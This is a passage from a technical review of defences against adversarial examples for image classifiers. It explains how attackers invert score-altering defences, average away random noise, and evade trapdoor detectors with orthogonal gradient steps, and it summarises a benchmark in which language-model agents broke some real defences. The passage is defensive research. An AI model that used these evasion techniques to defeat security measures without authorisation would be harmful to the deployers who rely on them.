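The first value is always at least $b + h\tau$, and the second is at most $b + h\tau$. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore tell which formula the defence used and solve it for $m$. For example, with $\tau = 6$, $h = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, the threshold is 1.8, and a true lead of 4 appears as either 4.6 or 0.6. If the attacker sees 4.6, which is above the threshold, they compute $(4.6 - 1.8)/0.7 = 4$. If they see 0.6, which is below it, they compute $(1.8 - 0.6)/0.3 = 4$.

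After this correction, Square Attack would have the true leads to work with again, and the ordinary attack left only 3.1% accuracy on the undefended network. Fu and colleagues don't include the corrected attack among their tactics. The protection therefore depends on keeping two numbers secret, and an attacker might estimate both from the jumps in the scores across a series of gradually changing images.

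### Random noise on every query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a simpler defence, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each picture before classifying it. A query attack decides whether a change helps by comparing two answers. If the attacker's change is $\mu u$ and the noise has strength $\nu$, the comparison becomes

$$f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2)$$

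where $f$ is the true label's lead and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent random draws. When $\nu$ is large compared with $\mu$, the difference between the two draws can hide the effect of the change. The attacker then keeps harmful changes and discards useful ones.

Qin and colleagues assume an attacker who sees scores, doesn't know the model or its training data, and can send up to 10,000 queries per picture. With a noise strength of 0.02 on a CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 96.60% to 93.60%. Square Attack's failure rate rose from 2% to 11.6%, and the average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 137 to 762. Fine-tuning the network on noisy pictures allowed stronger noise of 0.05, which raised the failure rate to 37.8% at a clean accuracy of 92.40%. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the failure rate rose from 0% to 10.1% and the average number of queries in a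 successful attack rose only from 77 to 82.

The first of the attacker's two obvious replies is to make larger test changes, so that their effect stands out from the noise. Qin and colleagues found that NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from random directions, almost never failed when its test changes were as large as the defender's noise, at 0.01. They conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well small noise protects a model. That work includes *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), which tested eight query attacks and reported that a little noise neutralises most attacks of this kind.

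An attacker can also send each picture several times and average the answers, as EOT does with gradients. Qin and colleagues' results for Square Attack don't support their claim that averaging has a limited effect. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers cut the attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% under the same limit of 10,000 queries, and successful attacks took 223 queries on average instead of 380. On ImageNet, the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 17.1%, though successful attacks took more queries. The claim fits NES better, since averaging barely helped it on CIFAR-10 and made it slightly worse on ImageNet, because the repeated queries left too few steps.

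Their theory doesn't settle the matter either, because it gives only an upper limit on how far an averaging attack may remain from its goal. Fu and colleagues point out that a defender needs a lower limit, since an attack may get much closer to its goal than the upper limit.

### Trapdoors

Trapdoors are meant for attackers who have the weights. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) plant an easy adversarial direction in the network rather than trying to make the gradient useless. An attacker who follows the gradient finds this direction before any natural one, and the defender then looks for its traces.

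For each label $y_t$ that the defender wants to protect, the defender picks a faint pattern $\Delta$, such as a few small squares of random colour, blended into the picture at 10% strength. Training minimises

$$L(h(x), y) + \lambda\, L(h(x + \Delta), y_t)$$

so the network learns to classify clean pictures correctly and to give the label $y_t$ to anything containing the pattern. The defender then averages the activations of a late layer over many pictures with the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature. When a new picture gets the label $y_t$, the detector computes the cosine between its activations and the signature, and rejects the picture if the cosine is too high.

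The basic attacker in Shan and colleagues' study knows the network's weights but not the detector or the training data. The researchers tested six attacks on four datasets. Nearly all the attacks fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, as the designers intended, but the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples while rejecting 5% of normal pictures. Protecting every label lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.04 percentage points.

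Transfer attacks did badly too. Even when the attacker had the original network without the trapdoors, at most 3% of the attacker's adversarial examples worked on the protected one. However, each example had to produce one chosen wrong label. The defence may be less effective against an attacker who accepts any wrong label, which is a much easier task.

### The partial break and what followed

Shan and colleagues gave Carlini early access to their code. Carlini's first attack, described in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), aimed to raise the classifier's loss and lower the similarity to the signature at the same time. That attack alone left the detector slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference.

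A weighted sum can waste the budget on one goal after the attack has already met it. Carlini's improved attack therefore works on one goal at a time. If the network already gives a wrong label, the attack lowers the similarity to the signature. Otherwise it raises the loss, but only in a direction that leaves the similarity unchanged for a small step:

$$g = g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d$$

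Here $g_x$ is the gradient of the loss and $g_d$ is the gradient of the similarity. (The formula in Carlini's paper has $\|g_d\|\,\|g_x\|$ in the denominator, which gives a perpendicular direction only if the two gradients are equally long or already perpendicular.)

At a setting that rejects 10% of normal pictures, the detector caught none of the resulting examples. The area under its detection curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, fell to 0.02. Keeping the signature secret didn't help, because an attacker can estimate it by making ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their activations. The attack took Carlini two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final result.

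The break was partial because it covered only the basic version. Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5% of the neurons, which the defender can change at any time, and by planting several trapdoors per label. On handwritten digits, an attack that knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time without the random choice of neurons and about 40% of the time with it. They called these results preliminary and asked for stronger attacks.

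Within a year, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, developed Carlini's idea of perpendicular steps and applied it to trapdoors with random neurons on CIFAR-10. With the detector set to reject 5% of normal pictures, every attack produced its chosen wrong label undetected, compared with 2% in the original evaluation. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the examples evaded their detector. The attacker knew both the network and the detector, which is more than the basic threat model allows, but Shan and colleagues had also tested attackers with that knowledge.

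### When cost matters

Chen and colleagues make the best case for taking the attacker's effort into account. They describe the attacker and the defender as "double-blind", because neither knows what the other is doing. An attacker must use queries just to discover that the scores are misleading, and then needs skill and time to work out how. The defender can switch to another curve in the meantime, and many real attackers would give up or choose an easier target.

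In 2018, Athalye and colleagues refused to count the extra computation an attack needs as robustness. Shan and colleagues took the same view of attacks on their own defence. Some of those attacks ran for 10,000 steps, which they called reasonable for an attacker and not a mitigating factor. Hiding gradients does not remove the adversarial examples, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can search for them without querying the service.

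An invented example shows what each side has right. Suppose that a service allows 1,000 queries per picture, and that an attack on the undefended model needs 200 on average. If every query has the same chance of completing the attack, the attack succeeds within $n$ queries with probability $1 - e^{-n/200}$. A defence that makes the search ten times as long changes the 200 to 2,000:

| Situation | Average queries needed | Queries available | Success rate |
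|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, secret weights | 200 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Defence, secret weights | 2,000 | 1,000 | 39% |
| Defence, attacker with ten accounts | 2,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Defence, leaked weights | 2,000 | No limit | Nearly 100% |

While the model stays secret and the limit holds, the defence stops about three-fifths of the attacks. It can also make an attack unprofitable. If each query costs a tenth of a cent, the defence raises the average cost of a successful attack from 20 cents to 2 dollars. That would deter someone who earns a dollar from each picture that fools the model, but not someone who earns 50 dollars.

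After the weights leak, the attacker can run the same search on a private copy. At 1,000 classifications per second, the defence raises the average time per picture from 0.2 seconds to 2 seconds. The attacker then needs only one query to send the finished picture to the service. In practice the attack would take less than two seconds, because AAA is a separate step after the network, and anyone with the weights can leave it out and run PGD on the network itself.

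The example overstates the protection from random noise, which made successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network only about 5.6 times as long and hardly affected their length on ImageNet. AAA instead stalled Square Attack. Accuracy was almost the same after 2,500 queries as after 100, and more queries of the same kind would probably not have helped. An attacker mainly needs a different search rule to get past AAA, and once someone publishes one, everyone else can use it without having to develop their own.

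A leak of the weights is also hard to undo. A defender can replace a noise setting, a curve or a trapdoor signature within minutes, but can't take back copied weights. Retraining helps only partly, since adversarial examples made on the old network may transfer to the new one.

### Automating the attacker's work

Part of the argument for hiding gradients is that it makes attacks take more human effort, such as Carlini's two and a half hours or the "considerable manual efforts" that Chen and colleagues expect from an adaptive attacker. A language model that could do this work would weaken the argument. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well such models can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. They chose this task because researchers do it regularly, so a model that could do it would be immediately useful to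 them.

The benchmark contains homework-like exercises, with code written to be attacked, and real defences with their original research code. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences. The researchers' agent, a language model set up to work through the task by itself, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%).

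These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what late-2026 models can do. Even a 21% success rate matters if each attempt takes few resources, because an attacker can try many targets and needs to break only some of them. But the benchmark covers defences whose code the attacker can read, so its results are better evidence of what happens after the code leaks or the defender publishes the method than of how well an unknown defence protects a service.

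### What a deployer can claim

A deployer of one of these defences can properly claim that it resists a named attack under stated conditions. For AAA, that could mean claiming that the CIFAR-10 network kept 80.59% accuracy under the standard Square Attack when the attacker could see the scores and had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries per picture. It would be wrong to call 80.59% the model's robust accuracy, or to rank it against the white-box accuracy of an adversarially trained network.

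The deployer should also state what has to stay secret. For AAA and the Dashed Line Defense, this includes both the weights and the rule that alters the scores. If the rule is public, the deployer should report accuracy under an attack designed against it that uses the full query limit, not just 100 queries. For random noise, the attack should average the results of repeated queries, with the number of repeats tuned to the limit. A query limit per account gives little protection unless the deployer can stop one person from opening many accounts.

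Alongside the main figure, the deployer should report accuracy under a label-only attack, under transferred adversarial examples, and under a white-box attack on the network with the obfuscation removed. The white-box figure is the best available estimate of the accuracy that would remain after a leak. For an ordinary network behind AAA, it would be close to zero.

These defences make most sense on top of a network that already has some real robustness. When Chen and colleagues added AAA to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 67.44% to 80.13%. Qin and colleagues added random noise to a different adversarially trained network, and the failure rate of Square Attack rose from 49.9% to 73.0%, while clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. If the weights leaked, the deployer would lose these gains but keep the robustness from adversarial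 training. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which AAA's designers had hoped to avoid.
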